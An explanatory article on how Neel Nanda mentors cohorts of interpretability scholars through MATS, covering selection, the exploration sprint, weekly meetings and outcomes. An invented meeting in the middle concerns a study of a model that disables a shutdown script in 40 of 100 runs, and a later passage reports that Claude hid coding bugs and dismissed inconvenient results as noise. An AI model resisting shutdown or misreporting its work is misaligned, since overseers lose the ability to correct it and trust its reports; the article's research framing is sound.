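# How Neel Nanda mentors many interpretability researchers at once through MATS

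## MATS, mechanistic interpretability and the growth of Nanda's stream

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Researchers in this field study what happens inside a trained neural network to explain its behaviour. Nanda also supervises junior researchers through MATS, a fellowship that pairs people new to AI safety with established mentors. He takes about eight at a time, twice a year, and by 2026 he had worked with about 60.

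In its retrospective on the winter of 2023–24, MATS named mentor time as its limiting constraint, with money for scholars close behind, and it turned away good applicants because it was short of both. A large stream like Nanda's helps MATS train more newcomers if one mentor can supervise eight people properly in a few hours a week, but otherwise its scholars are mostly teaching themselves.

### What MATS is

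MATS is a nonprofit that runs research fellowships in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), AI security and AI governance, mainly in Berkeley and London. It began as SERI MATS, short for Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ML Alignment Theory Scholars. *Stream–applicant matching*, MATS's analysis of its admissions, gives the current full name as Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security and puts a cohort at about 120 participants and about 100 mentors. Participants are called scholars, or fellows in the programme's newer documents.

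Each mentor, or small team of mentors, runs a stream, a group with its own research agenda and the main say in whom it admits. For most streams, applicants complete a general application and usually some central tests, then apply to particular streams. Mentors and applicants rank one another, and MATS makes the matches. In the research phase, scholars spend twelve weeks on a project under their mentor. Each scholar also has a research manager, a MATS staff member who works separately from the mentor and helps with planning and obstacles.

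MATS pays well for a training programme. For the cohort that runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, it pays scholars $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and provides up to $16,000 a month for computing in the technical streams. Scholars can apply for an extension of six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply get one. In its call for applications for that cohort, MATS counted 631 alumni. In 2026 MATS added its first autumn cohort, which lasts ten weeks, bringing the total to three cohorts a year. Nanda's stream runs only in summer and winter, according to *About Me*.

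### Mechanistic interpretability

Training a neural network sets a great many numbers, but nobody can tell how the network works just by reading them. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks work inside. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda described it as using a model's internals to understand the model.

In one example of mechanistic interpretability, Nanda examined the inside of a one-layer network to work out how it added two whole numbers modulo 113, which means starting again from zero on reaching 113, as a clock does at twelve. The network had turned each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding the angles added the numbers and a full turn brought the total back to zero. It held the values cos(wa) and sin(wa) for each input a, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113, and combined two inputs through identities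 such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). This is less impressive than it sounds because, as Nanda pointed out in an August 2023 podcast interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, the network never learned trigonometry in general and only had to memorise the sine at 113 points.

One person can do work like that on a tiny model, as Nanda did independently after leaving Anthropic. Researchers can also learn about large models from tiny ones. In a two-layer model, Nanda and his colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of a word and predict whatever came after it. By 2023 he had seen them in basically every model he had looked at, up to 70 billion parameters. The main attractions of an industrial laboratory are its secret models and computing power, but he thought both mattered much less for interpretability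 than for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

It also helped that hardly anyone was working on mechanistic interpretability. Nanda put the field at 30 to 50 people in 2023, up from about five when he got interested, and he recalled thinking that a year's work could make him one of its top researchers. By 2025 Wiblin was talking of hundreds of people, so that advantage has mostly gone. Newcomers can still do well, though. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, his August 2025 call for applicants, reports that five of his eight scholars at the time had arrived with minimal experience of the field and were doing fantastically. They had all passed a hard selection, so their success is evidence only about carefully chosen newcomers.

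Scholars' projects have also changed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Nanda wrote with Lewis Smith and six other colleagues, announced that the DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) described in *Interpretability team priorities update*. MATS's page for Nanda's stream, *Neel Nanda*, now allows both projects that study a model's internals in depth and projects that involve reading the model's written reasoning and editing it to see what changes. The second kind probably requires less specialised preparation than the modular addition work did.

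### Nanda's career

Nanda has no PhD. He interned at two trading firms before graduating in pure mathematics from Cambridge in 2020, and spent the following year on internships at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He says none of that work really suited him. Anthropic then offered him a job under Chris Olah, whom he credits with founding the field, and he helped to write *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper on how to reverse-engineer the type of network behind modern language models. He then left to work independently. He produced the modular addition result during that time, and says it convinced him that he could lead research rather than just help with someone else's.

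Nanda joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher. The team's lead stepped down a few months later and Nanda ended up leading the team "by accident", as he told 80,000 Hours when he was 26. He attributes his rise mostly to luck and timing, since people in a small, fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced members for reasons that have little to do with how good they are.

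Nanda had been in the field for less than two years when he took his first scholars. He doesn't seem to regard that as a handicap, and he advises people who want a mentor to write to junior researchers, who have more time than senior ones and know plenty that a beginner doesn't.

### The stream from 2022 to 2026

The list of mentors in SERI MATS's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* did not include Nanda in the spring of 2022. He was on the list that October, when SERI MATS invited applications for the winter cohort and told applicants to expect an hour or two a week with their mentor. That cohort had 58 scholars and 17 mentors, according to MATS's *Winter 2023*.

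By August 2023 Nanda had nine mentees, whom he met in the evenings, outside his job at DeepMind. MATS had included large groups like this from the start. Nanda told The Inside View that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and the original MATS mentor, had taken on seven people and given them his Fridays.

The following winter, the stream already looked much as it does now. MATS gave it an application deadline a week earlier than most others. Thirty people entered a month-long online trial, then called the training phase, and ten went on to Berkeley. For summer 2026, MATS staff announced a plan for about 32 people to enter the trial and about 8 to continue (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*). MATS has also published totals for summer 2023, so the stream can be compared with the whole programme.

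| Cohort | Scholars in MATS | Mentors in MATS | Scholars per mentor | Nanda's scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4 | 9 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | about 3 | 10 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | just over 1 | about 8 |

Nanda's stream has stayed the same size for three years, within a scholar or two, while the rest of MATS has added many mentors who take very few scholars each. Some of these mentors share a stream, so the average group is larger than the figure in the last row. Nanda's nine scholars in 2023 were about twice the average, and his current eight are several times the average.

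The growth is in the running total of people mentored. Nanda counted 50 junior researchers mentored in the three years to August 2025, about what six cohorts of eight or nine people would produce. The stream's page now gives two totals, about 60 scholars and about 50 alumni. The lower one matches Nanda's August 2025 count, so it is probably just out of date. Two more cohorts of eight since then would bring the total to about 66. Neither figure can include everyone who enters the online trial, because two cohorts of 32 would already exceed 60. If 60 is right, nearly one in ten MATS alumni has worked with Nanda.

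Neither Nanda nor MATS seems to have announced a separate intake figure for the cohort that starts in January 2027. People who finish his online trial without getting a place have a chance with at least one other mentor, Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now works for him at DeepMind. Conmy has his own winter 2027 stream, and on its MATS page, *Arthur Conmy*, he offers to interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with.

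### Why he takes so many

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that lots of researchers supervise people grudgingly, but he finds it really fun. In 2023 he attributed this to being extroverted enough to spend his evenings chatting with nine mentees about their projects. His interviewer had heard that one-hour calls with Nanda tended to last two hours.

Nanda's argument from impact is that he does far more good by making 10 to 20 other researchers better than he could by himself. This depends on supervision taking little of his time. In 2023 he said he had been pleasantly surprised that two hours a week per project was enough to produce good research, because the scholars did nearly all the execution on their own. At that rate, four projects took him one working day a week. Supervising them is worthwhile if what he adds to the four projects is worth more than what he would have done with that day. Only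 the part of each paper that would not have existed without him counts towards this seemingly low bar, and that part is hard to measure.

Mentoring was also training for Nanda. When he spoke to The Inside View, he was trying to take a larger role in leading DeepMind's interpretability team. He said that mentoring in his spare time for most of a year had taught him how to advise research, come up with ideas for others and lead a group. He later became the team's leader, but the vacancy was luck and he has said he didn't know whether he would be any good at the job, so this is only weak evidence that mentoring prepared him for it.

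Taking on extra scholars is harder for other mentors. When MATS surveyed its mentors in the winter of 2023–24, 95% said that time spent on one more scholar would come out of their own projects. MATS was short of money that winter and rationed places according to how valuable each additional scholar would be under each mentor. It noted that a new mentor's first scholar might be more valuable than an experienced mentor's eighth. Nanda still got ten scholars, so MATS thought his ninth and tenth were worth funding.

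There are few outside checks of that sort. Nanda has apparently never published an essay on mentoring, and the closest is a short passage in the August 2025 call on how a research supervisor adds value. Most public information about the stream comes from such calls, which are meant to attract applicants, and from friendly interviews. The MATS retrospectives are more systematic, but they mostly average over all mentors, and MATS has an interest in looking good.

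### The arrangement in outline

As Nanda described the process in August 2025, an applicant spends about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a small research problem and sends him a write-up. The best 32 or so enter the exploration phase, five paid weeks online that end with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight of them continue to the research phase, twelve weeks in person, in which each pair writes a paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week, or six hours a week in total for four pairs. Many scholars then take an extension of three to twelve months to finish the paper, and some publish a second. Applications for summer 2026 closed on 23 December 2025. The exploration phase ran from 2 February to 6 March, and the research phase began on 1 June and ended on 21 August, eight months after the application deadline.

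## Selection by work task, exploration phase and sprint

Nanda chooses his scholars by giving people research to do and judging the results, first in the solo application task and again in the sprint. He doesn't interview anyone. Applicants to other MATS streams for winter 2027 went through more steps. MATS asked them for written answers, two referees and a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who got further on the empirical track could face a coding test of three to five hours. Many mentors then added their own interviews and work tests.

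### The application task

Applicants choose their own interpretability problem. They can spend up to two hours on an executive summary in addition to the 12 to 20 hours of research, and general study beforehand doesn't count towards the limit. That study can easily take a newcomer longer than the task itself, since Nanda allows up to a month for the basics alone in his public guide to entering the field. He suggests many problems and prefers applications close to his current interests, though in August 2025 he said he was open to any application that showed strong research skill. Applicants can also send him work they have already done, which he holds to a higher standard.

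Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant states a hypothesis about what a model is doing, collects evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. In an older account of his stream, in MATS's *AI Interpretability*, Nanda wrote that he preferred a small, rigorous claim to a fascinating one that the evidence couldn't support. He warned newcomers against reading and theorising when they could be running experiments. He gave little weight to enthusiasm because it is easy to fake, but admitted to favouring people who were excited by the same research questions as he was.

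One successful applicant for summer 2026 published the project and a log of the hours it took as *My Neel Nanda MATS 10.0 Application*. The project was about sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into thousands of components, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. One autoencoder may have a single component for a concept that another splits among several. To find out which training documents cause these splits, the applicant used influence functions, which estimate how a trained system would change if a given document had been given more weight in training.

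The applicant spent most of the time on engineering. Six hours in, they had spent much of the time getting two software packages to work together. By hour nine they had lost a lot of time on a question they turned out not to care about, which they put down to stress. At hour 16 they estimated that without the engineering trouble they would have reached the same point in about five hours. In the last entry, at 21.5 hours, they left some tidying for the morning.

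The results were modest. The documents with the most influence on a component overlapped heavily with the documents that activated it most, but the applicant pointed out that this was partly a product of the method. A later experiment on what drives components together or apart found no evidence for the hypothesis it tested. The application still succeeded, which fits Nanda's stated liking for candour about weak evidence, though it's impossible to tell from one acceptance what he was rewarding. The applicant later thought the project had been far too complicated and wished they had spent two hours on each of four ideas before choosing one.

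Nanda tells applicants to use language models as much as they like, for code and for prose, because he wants to see how well they do research with the tools they would normally use. They remain responsible for quality, and he rejects documents that read like "LLM slop". By contrast, the general rule in MATS's *Summer 2026* bars applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it, and MATS may disqualify those who break this rule.

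His rule has probably changed what the task measures. The summer 2026 applicant first asked Claude to do the whole project in one go, which failed, and later used it to help draft the write-up. Models have improved a lot since December 2025. If a model can do most of a 12-hour project, the write-up shows less about the applicant's coding and more about how they chose the problem and checked the answer.

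### The exploration phase

For the first three of the five weeks, participants work part-time and choose how to spend their hours. They can learn techniques, read papers, go to talks, or work together on research projects that last a few days. The sprint that follows is full-time.

In his guides, Nanda also uses "exploration" for the second of a research project's four stages, which are ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. In that stage, the researcher investigates a problem to learn as much as possible about it before settling on a hypothesis. Nanda thinks this often takes up more than half of a project. In the understanding stage, the researcher tries hard to prove the hypothesis wrong. In distillation, they reduce the work to one to three claims and write them up with the evidence. The programme's exploration phase is broader, since a pair that finishes its sprint will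 have gone through all four stages.

One mentor can't supervise 32 people individually. In the research phase, Nanda gives each pair an hour and a half a week. At that rate, 16 pairs would take 24 hours a week, on top of his job. He told applicants in August 2025 that "there's one of me and 30+ of you", and that how much they gained would depend on how much effort they made.

The exploration phase used to have more of a syllabus. In winter 2023–24, Nanda did research live in front of the participants, brainstormed open problems and lectured on core techniques. MATS also lists reading groups on four well-known papers, discussion groups on questions such as whether the field is useful at all, and a lot of pair programming. The phase still has talks and sessions, but by 2025 Nanda described it as very self-driven and unstructured, and said people could get plenty out of it without attending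 them.

Nanda does much of his teaching through written guides on how to learn the field, run a project and write a paper. The guides contain many rules that a beginner can apply without asking anyone. For example, someone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and someone who has hit two or three dead ends can drop the problem. After each small project, the researcher should spend at least an hour working out what went wrong. Nanda advises people to start with skills that give quick feedback, such as running and interpreting experiments, and to leave research taste, the ability to judge which problems are worth pursuing, until later.

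He has also prepared a folder of text files to give to language models, with papers, tutorials, his own posts and the source code of the main software libraries. The default file is about 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) long, and in 2025 he suggested pasting all of it into Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and asking questions. This lets participants get a passable answer at any hour without waiting for Nanda. He believes better models are a good part of why his scholars improved noticeably from one cohort to the next.

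Nearly all of this is available to people he hasn't admitted. The guide recommends two to four weeks of projects lasting one to five days each, followed by sprints of one to two weeks, which is roughly the timetable of the exploration phase. Admission adds pay, a deadline, the talks, a chance of a place and, probably most usefully, about 30 other people learning the same things at the same time. They do the mini-projects together, and someone stuck on a bug is much more likely to get help from another participant than from Nanda. They are also competing for about eight places, but Nanda's impression is that people are mostly nice about it, partly because everyone needs a partner for the sprint.

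### The sprint in pairs

The sprint produces about 16 projects, and Nanda admits roughly one participant in four, based largely on these projects. He admitted one in three in winter 2023–24, and his older stream description gave the rate only as "less than half". Pairs admitted that winter continued their sprint projects in the research phase, so the sprint also gave them a two-week start on their papers.

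Working in pairs is a sensible test because scholars also work in pairs during the research phase, and it halves the number of projects Nanda has to judge. But it also makes it harder to tell who did what. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a software engineer describes how this went wrong in 2023. The engineer had already been through MATS once under other mentors, and reapplied only to Nanda. The engineer's sprint partner was younger and quite brilliant, and already had a project in mind. Because of the time difference, the partner started work first each day, the two overlapped partway through, and the engineer continued afterwards, always a day behind.

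After a week the partner was doing most of the work. He proposed that they split up and each build on what they had so far, and he told Nanda about the problem without saying which of them had fallen behind. The engineer struggled alone for a couple of days and then gave up, while the partner got a place.

The engineer came to think that the split was the best thing that could have happened, because if the partner had carried the project and got them both in, they would have faced two more months of the same trouble. If the partner had said nothing, Nanda might well have admitted someone who couldn't do the work. It seems just as possible for a good researcher to lose out because of a bad match. Nanda can take one member of a pair without the other, as he did here, but he has to work out which one from their joint work or from what the two tell him.

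### What happens to the others

About 24 people in each cohort don't advance. In the eighth MATS cohort, in summer 2025, five of them found other MATS mentors through taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. He didn't say how many people were in both groups. If the exploration phase had its usual 32 places, between 9 and 16 people left with neither a new mentor nor his help on a paper.

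Arthur Conmy, the mentor who offers to interview such people for winter 2027, has moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, according to his MATS page. He mainly wants people who execute fast, because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach speed. Two weeks of full-time research are a good way to show that speed, and someone who was a strong partner on a badly chosen problem might suit him well.

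People who leave at this point are also paid. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in a version covering the winter 2026 cohort, promises them $4,800 and encourages them to reapply. In winter 2023–24, 24 participants received $4,800 each, but another 15 received nothing because MATS was short of money. Reapplying may be worth the effort, since returning applicants do better than first-time applicants across MATS as a whole. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection over five cohorts and found that this is mostly because returning applicants pass the early stages more often.

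Nanda reports that the median participant rates the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. This is decent evidence that most people don't regret it, but much weaker evidence that they learned twice as much, because each is comparing five weeks they remember with five weeks they have to imagine. They also worked hard to get in, which tends to make people think well of an experience. The median covers all participants, so it could be high even if most of those who just missed a place were unhappy.

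MATS gave a different argument for the winter 2023–24 version, saying the phase was probably worthwhile even for people who went no further, since many people chose to audit it with no possibility of advancing. I would normally trust how people spend a month more than their answers on a form, but the auditors chose before they knew what the month would be like.

### Costs and fairness

The biggest burden falls on people who never reach the exploration phase. Nanda doesn't pay for the application task, and every hundred unsuccessful applicants spend at least 1,200 hours on it, or 30 working weeks, if they each stick to 12 hours. He says the task is useful practice whatever the outcome, and he has heard from rejected applicants who enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue research, though people who hated it are less likely to have written to him.

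The total isn't unusual for a fellowship of this kind. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 17.5 hours spent on a successful application to Astra, a fellowship run by Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley. But the initial application took only three of those hours, and the rest went on a coding test, a work test, a research assessment and an interview. Someone Astra turned down at the first stage would therefore have spent about three hours, whereas Nanda asks for all 12 before he turns anyone down. A short first screen would save a lot of wasted work, but the obvious criteria for it are credentials, which he is trying to ignore.

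Some applicants also have less free time than others. The summer 2026 applicant worked on a Thursday, a Friday and the following Monday, which is hard for someone with a job or small children. They also ran their experiments on four GH200s, powerful data-centre chips that most applicants won't have, and still felt short of computing power. They later wished they had done something simpler, so the chips may not have helped them much.

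The exploration phase has similar problems. Nanda warns that people with full-time jobs may struggle to make time for it and that some participants find the competition very stressful. Most events run from 5 to 8 p.m. in the UK, which in February is 1 to 4 a.m. in Singapore. The lack of structure doesn't suit everyone, but Nanda could defend it as part of the test, because scholars in the research phase have to work on their own for most of the week. The event times are harder to defend this way, because living in Asia has nothing to do with research ability.

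Nanda argues that a work sample lets him find the best applicants, not just those who look good on paper. He takes people from a wide range of backgrounds. Of the 33 scholars whose backgrounds he listed for the four cohorts before August 2025, 13 were master's students, doctoral students, recent PhDs or postdocs in machine learning. The other 20 included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. Most of these people probably had impressive CVs of some sort, but many weren't obvious choices for a research post.

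MATS's own figures give Nanda's approach some support, mainly because they show how badly the usual methods work. The MATS coding test predicted who got into the programme but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. All the application data together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. This is partly because mentors only rate people who got in, so most of those who did badly on the test are missing, which makes it look less useful. Nanda also calls his own assessments "super noisy". He should learn more from two weeks of real research than from a coding test, but I know of no published comparison between sprint results and later performance.

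The most direct comparison comes from MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, which covers a small group of summer 2026 applicants connected with Nanda's process. MATS had also scored them centrally, using language models to grade their materials against set criteria. Nine passed and 14 failed, all 14 well below the bar. At least one stream still ranked 8 of the 14 as people it wanted, nearly the same proportion as among those who passed (five of nine), so the central score didn't help predict which of these applicants a mentor would want. But some of those rankings could be Nanda's own, in which case they only confirm that his judgments differ from the central scores. Mentors' ratings of the people who got in would be a better test of which judgments were right, but MATS didn't yet have any for that cohort when it ran the analysis in May 2026.

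## The weekly meeting and what it leaves to the scholars

In the research phase, Nanda divides six hours of weekly meetings among four pairs of scholars, each writing one paper. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he could fit the meetings into one evening, and he also gives some help on Slack between them. Each pair meets with him for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over the twelve weeks. MATS expects scholars to work 40 hours a week, so a pair works about 960 hours in total, or about 53 hours for every hour with him.

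Scholars now probably get about as much of Nanda's time in total as they did in 2023, spread over a longer project. Each project got more time per week then, at two hours, but the summer 2023 programme lasted only eight weeks, according to MATS, so the total was about 16 hours.

Nanda's meetings stay at six hours a week only if each cohort leaves when the next one arrives, and in the 2025 interview he admitted that he wasn't very good at getting people to move on. He had about 16 scholars at the time and called it "kind of an issue". If each had kept a weekly meeting of the same length, the meetings would have taken 12 hours a week on top of his full-time job.

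*Applying to MATS* (MATS, 2026) reports that about 75% of scholars across the programme continue into an extension. Nanda takes a new cohort roughly every six months, so some overlap between cohorts is hard to avoid. If six of every eight scholars stay on, he has 14 at a time with six-month extensions and 20 with twelve-month ones. Mentors generally see scholars less often during the extension, so his actual load is probably below 12 hours. But the extension makes up about 60% of all the time scholars spend at MATS, so they do most of their work under lighter supervision.

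### Why Nanda thinks an hour and a half is enough

Nanda thinks a mentor should concentrate on research skills that take years to learn but only minutes to use. Scholars spend most of their week writing code, and they improve quickly because they soon find out whether it works. Their research taste in problems, directions and experiments improves much more slowly. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours rough figures for how long a researcher waits to find out whether they got something right.

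| Skill or decision | Wait for feedback |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Minutes to hours |
| Understanding a concept in interpretability | Hours |
| Designing an experiment | Days to weeks |
| Choosing a direction within a project | Weeks, perhaps months |
| Choosing a project | Months |

Nanda compares a researcher to a neural network in training, which needs a lot of good data. A scholar who spends twelve weeks on one paper gets about one piece of data on whether they chose a good project. A mentor who supervises four projects at a time, twice a year, gets eight. Running a large stream may therefore improve the mentor's judgement, provided he follows each project closely enough to know why it worked or failed.

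In August 2025 Nanda described his main role as lending scholars his research taste while they develop their own. He helps them choose a problem, decide which of several promising leads to follow, and recognise a dead end. When they have a hypothesis, he helps them design a clean experiment, think of other explanations for the result, and judge when the evidence is strong enough. He also points out papers and techniques they have missed. Some scholars mainly value having someone to report to each week who tells them whether their work is on track.

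Sometimes he supplies the problem too. He told The Inside View that one early scholar's paper, on how small networks combine permutations, grew out of a puzzle he had raised at a party. At the end of a project, he tries to get scholars to work much harder on explaining their results. He likes the joke that authors should spend equal time on the title, the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else, because so few readers get past the title.

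### An invented meeting

The meeting described below is invented, because there doesn't seem to be a public account of a real one. It develops an example Nanda used in the 2025 interview, in which a researcher wants to know why a model acts to preserve itself and comes to suspect that the model is just confused.

Suppose a pair is testing a model that disables a shutdown script in 40 of 100 runs so that it can finish its task. They think the model does this because the prompt is unclear about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown takes priority. They add a line giving the shutdown priority, and the count falls to 3. They bring a bar chart to the meeting and a plan to spend the next two weeks repeating the test on ten other models.

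The mentor points out that the result has two explanations. A confused model would behave better after the clarification, but so would a model that preferred to keep running and also followed clear orders. The mentor suggests giving the model a similar conflict in which its own survival isn't at stake. Partway through the task, it receives an instruction to delete a file it needs to finish. If it ignores this instruction in about 40 runs as well, confusion may be enough to explain the original result. If it nearly always deletes the file, the original result probably depends on something specific to shutdown. The test takes two days, and the pair should run it before touching the other ten models, because the answer may change what they want to measure.

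Suggesting this takes the mentor about five minutes and may save the pair two weeks. But the mentor hasn't looked at their code, so if the script that counts disabled shutdowns has a bug, the 40 and the 3 could both be wrong and nobody in the meeting would know.

### What the meeting can miss

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he often doesn't read his scholars' code and just hopes it isn't full of bugs. This is the weakest part of his case for short meetings. Coding gives fast feedback on mistakes that crash a program, but as Nanda said earlier in the interview, machine learning code goes wrong in confusing ways and often produces only bad performance, with no useful error message. A scholar can easily mistake a bug for a discovery, and even a mentor with excellent taste will then give advice about an effect that doesn't exist.

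Scholars may not have read all the code either. In early 2026, a scholar in another MATS stream used Claude for all their coding and found that it wrote working programs very quickly but also hid bugs and dismissed inconvenient results as noise.

As models take over more of the coding, scholars can run more experiments, and choosing the right ones matters more. Models aren't yet a good substitute for a mentor in making that choice. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

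If a pair makes a mistake the morning after a weekly meeting, they can waste most of 80 hours of work before the next one. They can ask for help on Slack, but they have to suspect a problem first. Nanda advises researchers to check every day or two whether they have learned anything, and to consider changing tools if they haven't. This should help a pair notice that their project has stalled, but it won't help if they are learning a lot about the wrong question.

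Nanda reduces these risks by choosing people who already work fairly well alone and have reasonable taste of their own, so his experience shows little about whether an hour and a half would be enough for a typical beginner. He may also add less this way, because a pair that would have found a decent problem anyway gains less from his help in choosing one. Nanda responds that even Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, who had already written several good interpretability papers when they became his scholars, say he added a fair amount. Both later took jobs on his team at DeepMind, so they aren't neutral, but they probably wouldn't have joined if they had found him useless.

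Nanda's research taste can also improve a pair's paper without improving their own taste, because they can follow a good suggestion without learning how he came up with it. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars to rate themselves before and after the programme. On a ten-point scale, they reported an average gain of 1.35 in research taste, compared with 1.53 in technical depth and 1.93 in breadth of knowledge. These are self-ratings from every stream, but they fit Nanda's view that taste develops slowly. Scholars could probably learn more by writing down what they expect him to recommend before each meeting, since each comparison with his actual advice would give them another data point.

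By Nanda's account, past scholars praise him for finding flaws, generating ideas and caring about their projects, but also say that he expects independence and can be fairly blunt. Bluntness makes sense in a short meeting, because a pair that misses a polite hint may lose a week, but it may also make scholars less willing to admit they are struggling. They already have a reason to keep quiet, since MATS relies partly on the mentor's endorsement when deciding who gets an extension. MATS has found that scholars sometimes hide problems from mentors for such reasons.

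### Partners and research managers

The scholar's partner does much of what Nanda has no time for. Partners can read each other's code, argue about a strange result on the day it appears, and keep the project moving when one of them is stuck. Pairing also halves the number of meetings. Meeting eight scholars separately for an hour and a half each would take Nanda 12 hours a week. The disadvantage is that each scholar makes fewer of the important decisions than they would alone.

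In the winter 2023–24 survey, 38% of scholars called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the rest chose their peers. MATS surveyed the whole programme and asked about the cohort in general, so these figures don't measure the value of a project partner. They do suggest that scholars learn a lot from people other than their mentor, including some things Nanda would otherwise have to teach them. The scholar who used Claude for coding learned in casual conversation with others at MATS that researchers elsewhere were already working on two of the scholar's ideas, and so avoided spending time on them.

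Scholars also get help from research managers, a role MATS developed in its current form in autumn 2023 in a trial with the mentor Ethan Perez. A staff member met each of Perez's scholars every week to ask about progress, bottlenecks, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez said these notes provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. According to MATS, research managers were meeting most scholars and mentors weekly by summer 2026.

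A research manager may be especially useful to Nanda's scholars. MATS lists him as based in London, while his winter 2026 scholars did their research phase in Berkeley, so many of their meetings were presumably video calls. A manager in the same building as the scholars can notice that two partners have stopped talking to each other and warn Nanda before the next call.

The measured benefits are modest. In the MATS survey, which again covers all streams, the median scholar said research management gave them 10 extra productive hours over the ten-week programme. The median scholar also reported getting 10% more done, which would be about 40 hours of full-time work, so at least one of these answers must be a loose guess. The median scholar said the meetings were worth as much to them as a $1,000 grant, and the median mentor said $3,000.

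Research managers mostly add to what mentors do, since 57% of mentors said they probably wouldn't have spent the extra time themselves. They are less able to replace a mentor's judgement, and 40% of mentors who had a research manager suggested that the managers could use more research experience. In the invented meeting above, a good research manager might have learned that the pair was worried about its result, but probably wouldn't have thought of the experiment with the deleted file.

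### How much time other mentors give

MATS tells scholars to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. In winter 2023–24, the median scholar reported two hours of contact a week and the average was three, because some mentors gave far more than others. Nanda's weekly hour and a half, plus messages on Slack, is probably close to the median.

Some scholars that winter had too little contact. One told MATS that towards the end they met their mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week, mostly to report progress, and did the project largely alone, with help from other people. Another enjoyed the freedom of having a mentor who knew the project only in outline, but would have liked the mentor to be more involved.

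Nanda's hours are ordinary, judging by how other mentors describe their own practice. MATS lists Conmy's arrangements for winter 2027, and an older MATS page lists those of Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher then at Apollo Research. Turner describes Team Shard, the stream he runs with Alex Cloud. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, hosts scholars in its own office.

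| Mentor or group | Regular meetings each week | Other contact |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda | 1.5 hours with each pair | Some Slack support |
| Conmy | 1 hour, in a group | Fairly frequent extra meetings; help with obstacles |
| Sharkey | 1 hour by default | Slack replies almost always within a day; detailed comments on public write-ups |
| Team Shard | About 45 minutes with each scholar | Weekly team lunch; occasional meetings with Cloud |
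| Alignment Research Center | At least 1 hour, sometimes 2 to 3 | About a quarter of the scholar's time spent with other researchers |

Turner advertises Team Shard as having some of the highest mentor investment in MATS, and contrasts it with streams that offer a half-hour call with a remote mentor. But Nanda gives the same 45 minutes per scholar if his hour and a half is split between two people, and each of them hears the whole conversation. Team Shard's advantage is probably the time outside meetings and its willingness to take longer choosing a project. In early 2026 its scholars spent about five of the twelve weeks exploring ideas, whereas Nanda's pairs in winter 2023–24 arrived with a project from the sprint. Five weeks of trying and rejecting ideas should give a scholar more practice in choosing problems, though it leaves less time to write a paper.

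So Nanda stands out mainly because he gives this ordinary amount of time to eight new people at once, after watching them do two weeks of full-time research. If he gave each scholar three hours one-on-one, the MATS average, his six hours would cover only two people, and each would have to benefit four times as much to produce the same total benefit. That seems unlikely for scholars he has chosen for their independence, because the most valuable advice, such as to drop a bad project, takes little time to give.

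It's more plausible for people who need help with the work itself. One junior MATS mentor told applicants that they were happy to do things like code review, which some senior mentors might be too busy for. Nanda's scholars mostly have to get that kind of help from one another.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, either because they have no time for their students or because they are good at research but not patient teachers. He is well known in his field, has a demanding job and at one point had 16 scholars, so he could easily lack time for them too. But he sets aside a fixed time for each pair and seems to enjoy supervising.

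His scholars also commit to him for months rather than years, which limits the damage from a bad match but makes each wasted week matter more. A month spent on a hopeless idea takes up a third of a scholar's research phase, compared with about 2% of a four-year doctorate. Nanda advises anyone considering a supervisor to ask that person's students, in private, how much time they get and what they would change. Applicants to his own stream have good reason to do the same, because most of the public feedback on his mentoring is his own summary of it.

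## What the scholars produced and how much it proves

In his August 2025 call for applicants, Nanda wrote that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He also counted 15 papers at top conferences. Seven alumni were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two more were leading research teams at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. He doesn't seem to have published newer career totals.

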